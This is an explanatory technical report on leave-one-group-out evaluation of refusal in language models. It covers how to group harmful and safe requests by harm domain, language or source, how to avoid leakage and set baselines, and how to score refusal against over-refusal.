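# Leave-one-group-out evaluation of refusal in language models

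## What refusal is and what leaving a group out tests

Leave-one-group-out evaluation tests whether what a model learned from some kinds of data carries over to a kind that was not in its training data. To apply it to refusal in language models, developers collect harmful requests of several kinds, such as fraud, weapons and malware, and train a model on all but one kind. They measure how often the model refuses requests of the missing kind, then repeat the process with a different kind missing until each has been left out once. The method is a form of cross-validation, a statistical technique, and has been used for longer in medical machine learning and computer vision than in work on chat assistants.

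Developers cannot anticipate every harmful request that users will send after release, so the training data cover only a sample. A high refusal rate on requests similar to those in training is weak evidence that the model will refuse the others.

### Refusal and over-refusal

A refusal is a response in which the model declines to do what the user asked. If a user asks for a text message that looks as if it comes from a bank and gets the reader to type in a PIN, most developers want the model to refuse. A bank employee's request for a notice explaining to customers how to recognise such messages shares most of the same vocabulary, but it is harmless and useful. Declining it is an over-refusal, which is the refusal of a request that the model should have answered. Which requests a model should answer depends on policy, so two evaluators with different policies can count the same response differently.

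An evaluator needs both harmful and harmless requests, because a model can pass a test of only harmful ones by declining everything and a test of only harmless ones by answering everything. More realistically, a model may have learned to decline any request that mentions both a bank and a PIN. It would be right to refuse the scammer but wrong to refuse the employee, and a test with only harmful requests would not reveal the mistake.

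The problem gets worse when a kind of request is missing from training. Training on refusals of fraud can make a model refuse more often in general. It would then refuse more weapons requests without having learned anything about which ones are harmful. It would also refuse more safe requests about weapons, so the usual score for a group is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on safe ones.

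### Why a random split is too easy

A model's results on its training data overstate how well it will do on new data. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) traces this observation to Larson in 1931. The simplest remedy is the hold-out, which trains the model on one part of the data and tests it on the rest. Cross-validation averages the results of several hold-outs. With 1,000 requests, an evaluator might shuffle them, split them into ten parts of 100, train on nine parts and test on the tenth, and do this ten times so that each part is the test set once. Leave-one-out is the extreme version, in which each test set is a single item. Stone, Allen and Geisser introduced it independently in the mid-1970s, and Geisser proposed splitting the data into a few parts instead to reduce computation.

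All of this assumes that the items are independent and come from the same distribution, in which case, as Arlot and Celisse put it, the test data can play the role of new data. Collections of harmful requests rarely meet this assumption. They often contain requests written from the same template or many variants of one idea. A shuffled split may therefore put a phishing message from a bank in the training part and the same message from a credit union in the test part, where the model can pass by recognising the template.

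Other fields ran into the same problem earlier. *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (2019) gives the example of protein data, where a random split puts close relatives of the training proteins into the test set, which inflates measured performance. It recommends leave-one-group-out evaluation. In work on identifying drones from their radio signals, researchers cut long recordings into short segments. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) explains that if segments of one recording are in both the training and test sets, the test measures fit within recordings and gives little information about performance on a new recording.

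Repeating cross-validation does not correct for splitting the data at the wrong level. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, point out that the score can be much the same every time, yet not measure performance on new people, because traces of each person remain in both the training and test sets. They note that 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people are still only 30 independent units if the claim concerns new people. By the same reasoning, 5,000 requests in six harm domains are six units if the claim concerns a new harm domain. They recommend deciding what will be new when the model is in use and holding that out. Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, reach nearly the same principle for survey, spatial and drifting data, and add that the training data in each round should represent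 the full dataset used to train the final model. Leaving out a whole group meets that second condition only roughly, since each round's training data lacks a group that the final training will include.

### Leaving out a whole group

A group is a set of requests that share a stated property, which may be a language, a harm domain (a subject area of harmful requests, such as fraud) or a data source (the dataset a request comes from). The meaning of the result depends on how evaluators define the groups, and keeping the groups separate takes some care.

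Suppose that there are K groups, G₁ to G_K, which together make up the data D. Call the fitting procedure A. One fold, meaning one round of the test, goes as follows:

1. Remove group Gₖ from D, harmful and safe requests alike.
2. Run A on the remaining K − 1 groups, which yields a model.
3. Score that model on Gₖ.

Leave-one-group-out evaluation runs one fold for each of the K groups. In symbols, with S for the score, the result of fold k is

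sₖ = S(A(D ∖ Gₖ), Gₖ), for k = 1, …, K.

The result is K scores from K different models. (Statisticians often use "fold" for the left-out data.) With four harm domains, the evaluator trains four times, and the model tested on malware requests has been trained to refuse only fraud, weapons and self-harm requests. The malware group is left out only of the data used to train refusal. The underlying language model's general training will almost certainly have included text about malware, and no fold removes that exposure.

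Leave-one-out trains on all the data but one item and tests on that item, repeating this for every item. For a claim about new groups, it is a far more lenient test than leave-one-group-out, because the rest of each left-out request's group stays in the training data. Baygin and colleagues note that the two methods coincide only when every group contains a single record.

When there are many groups, evaluators can leave out several at a time to reduce the number of training runs. Refusal studies usually have only a handful of harm domains or languages, so leaving out one at a time is practical, though K runs of fine-tuning a large model still take K times as much compute as one.

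### From statistics to domain generalisation

In statistics, the idea goes back at least to Rice and Silverman (1991), whom *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (2025) cites for "leave cluster out". A cluster there might be the patients of one hospital or the images of one person, which resemble one another for reasons the statistician wants to average away.

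Machine learning researchers approached the question expecting the new group to differ from the old ones, and wanted models that would still work on it. *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) dates the formal problem to Blanchard and colleagues in 2011, who wanted to sort cells in blood samples automatically. A classifier trained on past patients did poorly on new ones, and collecting fresh training data from every new patient was impractical. Muandet and colleagues later named the field domain generalisation, using "domain" for what this report calls a group. Zhou and colleagues report that Torralba and Efros's detector of people in photographs was 99.6% accurate on the image collection that supplied its training data and 11.8% accurate on a different collection.

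The field's standard test is the leave-one-domain-out rule, which Zhou and colleagues define as training on one or more domains and testing on the others without any adaptation. This definition does not require testing on every domain in turn, so a reader cannot tell from the label alone whether a study did so.

Rotating the left-out domain does not settle how to choose training settings, such as the learning rate or when to stop. Researchers have to choose these without using the left-out domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that many earlier papers did not report how these settings were chosen. It compared three ways of choosing them for nine training algorithms on seven image datasets, leaving out each domain in turn for the final test. The accuracies below are for plain training on the pooled data, averaged over the seven datasets.

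| Selection method | Data that decide the choice of settings | Mean accuracy on the hidden domain |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | A reserved slice of every training domain, pooled | 67.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation | Each training domain in turn, absent from that round's training | 63.8% |
| Test-domain validation ("oracle") | A slice of the hidden test domain | 68.9% |

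Training-domain validation assumes that the hidden domain resembles the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation assumes that all the domains, including the hidden one, are drawn from a wider population, and that the aim is to do well on average across it. This is more plausible for patients in a clinic than for harm domains, which come from a list that somebody wrote. Test-domain validation uses the data that were supposed to be unseen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept it as a valid benchmarking method. They limited it to 20 queries per algorithm and asked researchers who use it to disclose that they did. In a refusal study, adjusting a prompt until it works on the left-out group and then reporting the score on that group is test-domain validation, even if the study does not call it that.

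Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation did worst even though it imitates the final test most closely, probably in part because it trains the models it compares on fewer domains. On a dataset with four domains, hiding one for the final test leaves three, and every trial run then learns from two. The gap also depends heavily on a single dataset, an artificial one of coloured digits in which the relation between image and label changes from domain to domain. Plain training scored 52.0% there with training-domain validation and 34.2% with leave-one-domain-out. Without that dataset, the two averages are 69.5% and 68.7%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz caution that the higher score does not make training-domain validation the right way to choose a model.

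### An early case with language models

Tekiroğlu, Bonaldi and colleagues (2022) applied the rotation to text generation on a subject close to refusal. In *Using Pre-Trained Language Models for Producing Counter Narratives Against Hate Speech*, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model by today's standards, to write replies that argue against hateful messages. They then trained five versions, each without one target of hate: Jews, LGBT+ people, migrants, Muslims or women. They tested each version on 600 hateful messages about the target missing from its training. Messages about people of colour and about disabled people always stayed in the training data, so the rotation covered five of the seven named targets.

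The replies overlapped much less with the experts' reference replies than in an earlier experiment where every target appeared in both the training and test data. The five versions scored between 0.160 and 0.176 on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences, while GPT-2 scored 0.264 in the earlier experiment. This comparison somewhat overstates the loss, because the researchers kept the best of 20 replies to each message in the earlier experiment but only the best of five in the rotation.

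Overlap was highest when the left-out target was Muslims or women, and the training data contained a target related to each: Jews, as another religious group, and LGBT+ people, whom the researchers link to women through questions of gender. Tekiroğlu and colleagues conclude that success on a new target depends more on having a closely related target in training than on general similarity to the training data. Five targets are a small basis for that conclusion. If it also holds for refusal, a good score on a left-out group may mean only that a closely related group stayed in the training data. The study tested how well models reply to hate speech, however, and did not measure whether they refused anything.

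### Testing a procedure and testing a finished model

Each fold trains a new model, so the K scores belong to K different models, which are not normally released. Developers usually refit on all K groups afterward to avoid wasting data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include this step in their leave-one-domain-out method, which chooses settings by holding out each training domain in turn and then retrains on all of them. The released model has therefore seen every group, so testing it on those groups can't show how it handles an unfamiliar one.

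The scores are evidence about the procedure that produced the models, not about any one model. Statisticians make the same distinction for ordinary cross-validation, which evaluates a training procedure rather than the particular model it produces (*Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate*, 2023). In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved that for linear regression fitted by ordinary least squares, with normally distributed noise and given inputs, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. The estimate therefore can't show whether a particular fit was lucky. Hornung and colleagues are less concerned about this in practice, because the errors of single models average out to the error of the procedure, so the two should usually be close. The proof covers linear models and independent data, so for fine-tuned language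 models it is at most a warning. But a developer who wants to vouch for one released model also has to test that model, on requests from outside all K groups.

Arlot and Celisse show that cross-validation usually underestimates the final model's performance, because the models it tests are trained on less data. The same probably holds here, since each tested model is trained on K − 1 groups and the final model is refitted on all K. The final model would then handle a new kind of request somewhat better than the estimate.

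For refusal, "procedure" covers more than the training run. It takes in anything that somebody adjusted after looking at data:

- the set of example requests and responses, and the recipe for training on them;
- a system prompt, meaning standing instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's request;
- a classifier that screens requests before the model answers;
- the threshold above which that classifier blocks a request.

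Each of these must be redone in each fold without the left-out group. If a team rewrites its system prompt after reading failures in all six harm domains, and then leaves each domain out of the fine-tuning data only, the prompt still contains information about the left-out domain in every fold. Baygin and colleagues state the general rule that any data-dependent operation must exclude the observations later used to estimate performance.

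An evaluator outside the company often has only the finished model and does not know what data it was trained on. The evaluator can still send it requests about fraud, weapons and malware and report a refusal score for each. Nobody held a group out of training, so this is not a leave-one-group-out evaluation, although the table of scores looks the same. A high score for malware may reflect thousands of malware refusals in the training data. These scores are useful for finding where a model is weak, but they do not show whether its refusals carry over to new kinds of request.

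The evaluator can still leave out one group at a time when fitting their own additions to the model, such as a system prompt or a blocking threshold. They might tune the addition on five harm domains, test it on the sixth, and repeat until each domain has been left out once. The result applies to that prompt or threshold when used with that particular model. The model may already have been trained to refuse requests in the left-out domain, so the evaluator also needs its score there without the addition.

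## Choosing the groups and keeping them separate

An evaluator can group requests by any of their properties, such as subject, language, author or format. For refusal, five groupings are the obvious candidates.

| Grouping | Example of a group that one fold leaves out | Question that the score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harm domain | All requests about weapons | Does refusal carry over to a subject missing from training? |
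| Language | All requests in Swahili | Does refusal learned in other languages work in Swahili? |
| Data source | All requests from one published dataset | Does refusal survive a change of authors, wording and labelling rules? |
| Form of request | All requests that come with a long background text | Does the model refuse harmful requests in an unfamiliar format? |
| Demographic group mentioned | All requests for insults about Sikhs | Does refusal extend to people whom the training requests never mentioned? |

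Holding out a data source changes several things at once, because datasets differ in who wrote the requests, how long the requests are, and what the datasets' makers counted as harmful. A poor score on a held-out source shows that something failed to carry over, but not what it was. Researchers have still held out each source in turn to test classifiers of harmful prompts, and of the five groupings, this one is probably the closest to the change from a developer's own data to real users.

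Baygin and colleagues' rule is to hold out what will be new in use. Under that rule, a company about to open its chatbot to Swahili speakers would learn little from holding out weapons requests. All five groupings also require someone to choose the property to group by in advance, so they cannot reveal a weakness tied to a property nobody considered.

### Two ways to divide HarmBench

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 510 "behaviours", each describing something that a model should refuse to do. Every behaviour has two labels. The semantic label gives one of seven subjects: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities and general harm. The functional label gives the form. 200 behaviours are standard, meaning short and self-contained, 100 are contextual and come with a background text,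 100 are requests for copyrighted material, and 110 refer to an image.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, audited the text part of the benchmark and counted 67 cybercrime requests and 99 contextual ones among 398. A fold without cybercrime keeps the other six subjects in training, most of them in both standard and contextual form. A fold without contextual requests keeps plenty of standard cybercrime requests in training. A model could do well on one of these folds and badly on the other. Copyright is the exception. The category contains the same 100 requests whether requests are grouped by subject or by form, so a low score could come from either. Stewart and colleagues also point out that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training. A copyright fold may therefore measure something other than refusal.

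The researchers mainly asked whether a single tendency to refuse explains which requests each of 81 language models passes. They fitted statistical models to part of the results, predicted the rest, and measured the error by log-loss (lower is better). The best statistical model with one tendency scored 0.322, one with a tendency for each of the three forms scored 0.258, and one with a tendency for each of the seven subjects scored 0.255. So three forms account for the differences between language models almost as well as seven subjects do. Copyright explains only part of this result, because separating standard from contextual requests still lowered the log-loss from 0.293 to 0.278 after the researchers removed the copyright items.

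An evaluator who holds out only harm domains in turn would therefore average over a difference in form that matters about as much as domain. However, the audit compared finished models, so it doesn't show whether training on one form carries over to another. It also used scores from two language models rather than HarmBench's own classifier.

HarmBench's official split does not test this either. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 behaviours for development and 410 for testing, and sampled from every combination of subject and form so that each combination would appear in both sets. That is sensible for comparing attacks and defences, but a team that tunes its refusal training on the 100 and reports results on the 410 has tested its model only on kinds of request that were also in the development set.

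### A difference that harm domains hide

In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) took 800 requests for hateful or demeaning text and replaced the target in each with 41 different groups, so that the versions of a request differed only in the group named. The groups were defined by gender, sexual orientation, religion or nationality. They sent the resulting 32,800 requests to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

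Among religions, every model refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Among nationalities, Mexicans were always in the top three for refusals, while Americans, Canadians and the French were consistently near the bottom. The differences were statistically significant for every model and attribute except GPT-4o on gender. The paper gives two p-values for that case, 0.087 and 0.209, both above its threshold of 0.05. If the requests were grouped by harm domain, nearly all of them would fall under hate speech or harassment and produce one refusal rate.

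The gap affects even the groups that the models protect well. When Llama had written hateful text about one group and refused to do so about another, Khorramrouz and Levy asked it to adapt the existing text to the second group. Their annotators judged about 90% of 500 such attempts successful.

The study tested finished models from 2024 once, in English, and none of them had been trained with a demographic group held out. It also included no harmless requests about the same groups, so part of the difference may come from a general tendency to refuse requests about some of them, harmful or not.

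### Few broad groups or many narrow ones

Taxonomies of harm vary widely in size. *Opir* (2026), which introduces a family of safety classifiers, uses 16 categories at the top level, 126 at the next and 854 at the bottom. Holding out each bottom-level category in turn would take 854 training runs, and most would be uninformative because dozens of closely related categories would remain in the training data.

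Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, measured this kind of closeness in a dataset with 19 harm categories. The labels for economic crime and white-collar crime had a correlation of 0.55, and privacy violation was also clearly associated with cybercrime. Leaving out white-collar crime but keeping economic crime in training is a mild test, especially if refusal resembles the hate-speech replies that Tekiroğlu and colleagues studied, where a closely related target in training seemed to matter most. Ji and colleagues describe a trade-off between making the categories finer and keeping them distinct.

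Narrow groups also contain few requests. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a refusal benchmark, divides 440 requests evenly among 44 topics. With ten requests per topic, one changed response moves a topic's refusal rate by ten percentage points.

The problem with broad groups is that they can be very unequal in size. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper on safety training at OpenAI, the "Illicit" category holds 67.13% of the safety-related prompts. Excluding it would leave only about a third of those prompts for training, so a poor score on Illicit requests could come from the small training set or from the unfamiliar subject. To separate these causes, the evaluator can train a comparison model on an equally small random sample from all categories and test it on Illicit requests outside that sample.

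A reasonable compromise is to leave out whole top-level categories and report scores for the subcategories inside them. The training data then contains fewer requests similar to the held-out ones, and the evaluator can still see, for example, that a model refuses ransomware requests but answers phishing ones.

Safe requests on a sensitive subject should also be held out in the same fold as harmful requests on that subject. Opir's taxonomy, for example, includes categories for harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as defensive cybersecurity. If an evaluator holds out cybercrime but treats defensive cybersecurity as a separate group, the model still learns during training which security questions are acceptable.

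### Crossed groups

Two groupings cross when every group in one contains requests from every group in the other. Six harm domains and five languages, for example, give 30 combinations, which an evaluator can leave out in four ways.

| Left out | Combinations in training | Combinations in the test | What is new to the refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 24 | 6 | The language; every harm domain is familiar |
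| One harm domain | 25 | 5 | The domain; every language is familiar |
| One combination | 29 | 1 | Only the pairing |
| One language and one domain, tested where they meet | 20 | 1 | Both |

A good score on held-out Swahili therefore supports a claim about familiar harms in Swahili. To support a claim about unfamiliar harms in Swahili, the evaluator also has to leave out a domain. Testing every pairing of language and domain this way takes 30 folds, and each fold leaves nine language-domain combinations unused.

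Scores for single groups may not predict the score for a combination. Khorramrouz and Levy also tested 24 combined identities, such as Mexican men. Combining two heavily refused groups usually gave a refusal rate between the rates for each group alone. But adding a transgender identity to a rarely refused nationality or religion often raised the rate significantly. With GPT-4o, some combinations drew more refusals than transgender people did alone.

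Crossing is a particular problem when a dataset contains many versions of the same requests. SORRY-Bench adds 20 linguistic variations of each of its 440 requests, which makes 8,800 more. If an evaluator leaves out one variation, the same 440 requests stay in training in 20 other versions, including the original, so a model can pass by remembering them. The same would happen if an evaluator reused the 800 templates from the selective refusal study and left out only the requests about Sikhs, since each template would remain in training with 40 other names. In both cases the evaluator should also reserve some base requests or templates for testing only.

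### Groups confounded with their source

Two properties are confounded when they vary together, so that nobody can tell from the data which one caused a result. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) combines harmful requests from three published benchmarks, none of which covered privacy or suicide and self-harm under the paper's taxonomy, so the researchers wrote 30 requests by hand to fill the gap. If somebody used this pool for a rotation, the folds without privacy or self-harm would also be the folds without handwritten requests. A low score might mean that refusal did not carry over to self-harm, or that the model had never trained on requests in these researchers' style.

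Confounding can raise a score as well. Ji and colleagues had one language model write 63.6% of their prompts and another write 14.0%. They generated the prompts for each harm category separately, using guidelines and examples specific to it. Each category may therefore have its own style, which would make a held-out category differ from the others by more than its subject. But a single model's writing style probably also appears across all 19 categories. A model that has learned to refuse prompts in that style could do well on every held-out category and still answer a harmful request typed by a person.

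When the groups are languages, the translator plays the same role. If one translation system produced all the Swahili requests, the Swahili fold tests refusal on that system's phrasing, and Swahili speakers may phrase the same requests quite differently.

The best remedy is to collect each group from at least two sources and check whether the score differs between sources. Templates in which only the group's name changes also remove differences in style, but they introduce the repeated wording described above.

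### Steps for separating the groups

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied whether different kinds of harmful response share a mechanism inside the model, which required separate harm domains. They had a language model label every request in AdvBench, a set of machine-written harmful prompts, with all the categories that applied. To work on malware and test on privacy, they kept the requests labelled malware but not privacy. A request for malware that steals personal data belongs to both categories, so they excluded it. They then checked by hand that no privacy requests remained, and removed any request that also involved malware from the privacy test set.

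A refusal study can follow the same procedure with a few additions:

1. Check whether each request is really harmful or really safe.
2. Label it with every group to which it belongs, and record its source and the original from which anyone translated or adapted it.
3. In each fold, drop from training every request that carries the held-out group's label, even if it carries other labels too.
4. Drop near-duplicates and translations of test requests from training, whatever their labels.
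5. Read a sample of the remaining training and test requests.
6. Count what is left in each fold.

The initial check matters because published labels are not always reliable for this purpose. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) sorted 390 requests from SORRY-Bench and judged only 296 of them clearly harmful. Of the rest, 29 had both harmful and legitimate uses, 33 only broke a policy and 32 were not harmful. If many of those 32 were in one group, a model that rightly answered them would get a low refusal score for that group.

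Datasets also borrow from each other. To use JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, as a separate test, *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* had to discard 45 of them because they came from the same sources as requests already in its pool. An evaluator who held out JailbreakBench by name alone would have counted those 45 as new. Within the pool of nearly 900 requests, 0.019% of the almost 400,000 pairs had a similarity above 0.80, so some 70 pairs would still need checking. Similarity measures built for one language will miss translations, so it is worth keeping a record of each request's original.

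Neither people nor models label groups consistently enough for an evaluator to rely on the labels without reading the requests. Ji and colleagues report that their annotators disagreed about harm categories, and a classifier they trained on the labels reproduced them exactly in 71.3% of cases. Their labels also describe a question together with its answer, so the same question can have different labels in different rows. An evaluator who wants to group requests therefore has to label each request without its answer.

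After filtering, a fold may have too few requests left to be usable. Orgad and colleagues ran a comparison only if at least 50 requests remained, because smaller sets often damaged the model's general abilities. That threshold suits their method, which deletes parameters, and fine-tuning may need a different one.

### A request that belongs to two groups

Suppose a user asks for an advertisement selling forged opioid prescriptions. The request involves both fraud and drugs. HarmBench lists "fraud & scams" under illegal activities and "illegal drugs" under chemical and biological weapons or drugs, so a single subject label can cover only one of them. If the request is labelled fraud, it stays in the training set when the evaluator leaves out drugs, and the model is still trained to refuse a drugs request.

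Suppose the data contain 100 harmful requests about fraud and 80 about drugs, and 12 of these requests belong to both groups. When drugs is the held-out group, all 80 drug requests are removed from the training data, including the 12 that are also about fraud, so 88 fraud requests remain. The remaining requests are the set D ∖ Gₖ from the definition of a fold, provided that Gₖ includes every request labeled as drugs, not just those whose main label is drugs.

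The model has trained on 88 fraud requests, so in testing it may refuse the forged prescriptions because they are fraudulent, even if it has learned nothing about drugs. The evaluator should calculate the main score from the 68 requests that involve only drugs and report the 12 mixed ones separately. Keeping the mixed requests makes the test more realistic, because real requests often mix harms, though dropping them would be cleaner.

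The same rule applies to safe requests. A pharmacist's question about how to spot a forged prescription belongs to both groups, so the evaluator removes it from training when either group is held out. A request to advertise forged sick notes is harder to handle. It has no drugs label, so the labels alone would keep it in training for the drugs fold, but it may match the prescription advertisement word for word except for the product. The check for near-duplicates should catch it, and the evaluator should drop it from that fold's training data if the prescription request is in the test set.

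### Prior exposure

Holding out the drugs group does not remove what the model learned about drugs during pretraining, when it was trained on a very large body of text. If the model has already had safety training, its developer may have included refusals of requests about drugs. The model may also have been trained on the test requests themselves, since benchmarks such as HarmBench and AdvBench have been public for years.

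Starting from a model that has only been pretrained helps keep the groups separate but does not guarantee it. Orgad and colleagues found that pretrained models in the Qwen family already refused some harmful requests, and they suspect that these models had received at least some safety training.

To get a baseline, the evaluator tests the starting model on harmful and safe requests from the held-out group before any new training. Suppose the starting model refuses 60% of harmful drugs requests and 10% of safe ones. Its refusal score, the difference between the two rates, is 50 points. After training on the other harm domains, it refuses 85% and 15%, a score of 70. If the 20-point gain is larger than the variation between repeated runs, it shows that the new training changed how the model responds to drugs requests, even though the training included none.

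Two explanations fit the 20-point gain equally well. The model may have extended what it learned about fraud and weapons to drugs. Or it may have learned to refuse drugs requests in earlier training, and the new training only made it refuse them more often.

If the starting model already refuses most of the test requests, its refusal rate has little room to rise. Stewart and colleagues found that the average pass rate across models was between 92% and 94% on three of the four datasets they considered. With a baseline that high, an evaluator needs harder requests or a starting model that refuses less.

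A low baseline doesn't prove that the group is unfamiliar either, because a model can recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. Orgad and colleagues tested recognition separately by asking models a yes-or-no question about whether each request was harmful, then averaging their accuracy on harmful requests with their accuracy on harmless ones. Asking the starting model the same question about the held-out group would show whether it could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If it could, the new training probably taught it to act on a distinction it had already learned. To establish that the group was new to the model, the evaluator would have to search the earlier training data, which is possible only for the few models whose developers publish that data.

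## Running the test and scoring refusal in each group

After separating the groups, an evaluator can run the test in eight steps. The first two come before any training, because changing the recipe after seeing a held-out group's results amounts to tuning on that group.

1. Write down the recipe: the starting model, the training method, the system prompt, the settings to try and the rule for choosing among them.
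2. In every group, reserve some harmful and some safe requests for testing. No model trains on these in any fold.
3. Pick a group to hold out. Remove every request that carries its label from the training data, along with near-duplicates of its test requests.
4. Set aside part of the remaining data as an inner hold-out. Train one model per candidate setting on the rest, and keep the setting with the best refusal score on the inner hold-out.
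5. With that setting, train on all the remaining training data, inner hold-out included. Do this several times with different random seeds.
6. Send the held-out group's test requests to each of these models and save the responses.
7. Return to step 3 with the next group.
8. After the last fold, label all the saved responses by the same method and calculate each group's score.

A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, and results can differ noticeably between seeds. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, fine-tuned a small chat model on 2,000 school mathematics problems and measured how often it still refused harmful requests. They compared four versions of the training method with five seeds each. Average refusal rates ranged from 81.0% to 89.2%, and the standard deviation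 between seeds was between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. With a single run of each version, a difference of five points could easily have been due to chance. Each seed also drew a new sample of training problems, which all four versions shared, so an easier sample could not explain a difference between versions. The same pairing works for comparing two refusal recipes fold by fold.

The recipe includes the system prompt because it can greatly change refusal rates. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tried four alternative system prompts on five finished models with 36 biology requests. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 points for the two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three.

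### Tuning without the held-out group

The inner hold-out in step 4 can be a slice of every training group or one whole training group. These are the first two selection methods that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared on image datasets, and the slice did slightly better on most of them. Researchers have not settled on one method. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) tested 16 training algorithms on seven image datasets and used the customary selection method for each dataset. They used slices of the training domains for three datasets, separate validation domains for two, and the test domain itself for the other two.

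For refusal, holding out a slice takes fewer resources and is a reasonable default, but it favours settings that fit the familiar groups closely, such as a long training run, and these may carry over worst. Holding out a whole inner group comes closer to the real test. Either way, the inner hold-out needs safe requests too, or the evaluator will choose the setting that makes the model refuse most. The evaluator has to repeat the tuning in each fold, like every other step that depends on data.

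### Two comparison models for each group

A held-out score means little on its own, so the evaluator should also send the same test requests to the starting model and to a model trained on all the groups. In the drugs example, the starting model had a refusal score of 0.50, and the model trained without drugs requests had 0.70. That gain of 0.20 came from training on the other groups. The difference between 0.70 and the all-groups model's score shows how much drugs requests would have added.

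| Starting model | Trained without the group | Trained on all groups | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.74 | Most of the benefit carries over |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.95 | The group needs its own training data |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 | The recipe fails on this group even with its data |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | The starting model left too little room to tell |

Without the all-groups model, the second and third rows would look identical, although one calls for more data and the other for a different training recipe. The all-groups model should train on the same number of requests as the others, because otherwise part of its advantage would come from having more data.

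The starting model is a slightly unfair baseline if it is already a chat model, because fine-tuning on almost anything can change how often it refuses. In Heimann and Jacob's experiment, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct refused 95.5% of harmful requests before training on the mathematics problems and 81.0% after ordinary training on them. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still refused 97.8% after the same kind of training, but only 49.6% after training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers. Refusal training may therefore have to make up a loss before it shows any gain. To separate the effect of refusal training from that of fine-tuning itself, an evaluator can fine-tune one more model on the same amount of harmless data with no refusals in it.

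### Cost and cheaper designs

Eight groups and three seeds need 8 × 3 = 24 training runs. The all-groups model adds three, and the starting model needs none.

Tuning can take more training runs than the test itself. With five candidate settings and a slice of the training data as the inner hold-out, each fold needs five extra runs, or 40 in total. If the inner hold-out is a whole group and each training group takes a turn, each fold has seven inner rounds, which makes 8 × 7 × 5 = 280 runs. Half of these are duplicates, because a model trained without fraud and drugs can be used in both the drugs fold, where the evaluator checks it on fraud, and the fraud fold, where the evaluator checks it on drugs. Training each of the 28 pairs of held-out groups only once per setting reduces the total to 140 runs.

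An evaluator who cannot afford the full rotation has two main alternatives.

| Design with 8 groups and 3 seeds | Training runs before tuning | Groups in training | Groups with a held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out one group at a time | 24 | 7 | 8 |
| Hold out two at a time, in four fixed pairs | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| Hold out the same two groups throughout | 3 | 6 | 2 |

Holding out groups in pairs takes half as many runs and still gives every group a score, but the scores depend on the pairing. If fraud and cybercrime are held out together, training on one can't improve refusal on the other, so the test is harder than if fraud is paired with self-harm. Pairing related groups is probably better for a developer worried about truly unfamiliar requests, but the scores are then not comparable with those from holding out one group at a time.

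A fixed held-out set makes sense when the developer knows what will be new, such as the language of the next market. Ye and colleagues rotated the test domain on three of their datasets but kept it fixed on the other four, including the coloured digits mentioned earlier, because rotation would have destroyed the splits that the datasets' makers had designed. For refusal, two held-out groups are a small sample and may happen to give a good result. Testing only on weapons and fraud also gives no score for the six groups that stayed in training.

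The coloured digits also illustrate correlation shift, which holding out a harm domain does not reliably produce. Ye and colleagues use this term for a change in how familiar features (here, colour) relate to the label. They contrast it with diversity shift, where the test contains features that training lacked. Holding out a weapons group produces mostly diversity shift. Correlation shift would occur if a word like "kill" came mostly with harmful requests in training but mostly with harmless ones in use. Most of the algorithms they tested beat plain training on at most one of the two kinds of shift. Harmless requests with alarming vocabulary can reveal correlation shift in a refusal test.

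### The refusal score

For group k, let Hₖ be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and Bₖ the share of safe requests that it refuses. The refusal score is

Sₖ = Hₖ − Bₖ.

The score is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on safe ones. In statistics this is called Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 8% of safe ones scores 0.90 − 0.08 = 0.82. A model that refuses everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, one that answers everything scores 0 − 0 = 0, and one that refuses 30% of requests at random scores 0 on average. The maximum is 1, and a negative score means that the model refuses safe requests more often than harmful ones. The score does not depend on how many harmful and safe requests a group contains, so groups with different mixtures can be compared on the same scale.

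The score counts one percentage point of missed harmful requests and one point of over-refusal as equally bad, which many developers would not accept. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and 17% of safe ones also gets 0.82. Heimann and Jacob report that after ordinary training on the mathematics problems, refusal of harmful requests fell from 95.5% to 81.0% and refusal of safe requests fell from 19.8% to 7.3%. The score moved only from 0.757 to 0.737, although the model now failed to refuse about four times as many harmful requests. Both rates should therefore appear next to every score.

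### Matched harmful and safe requests

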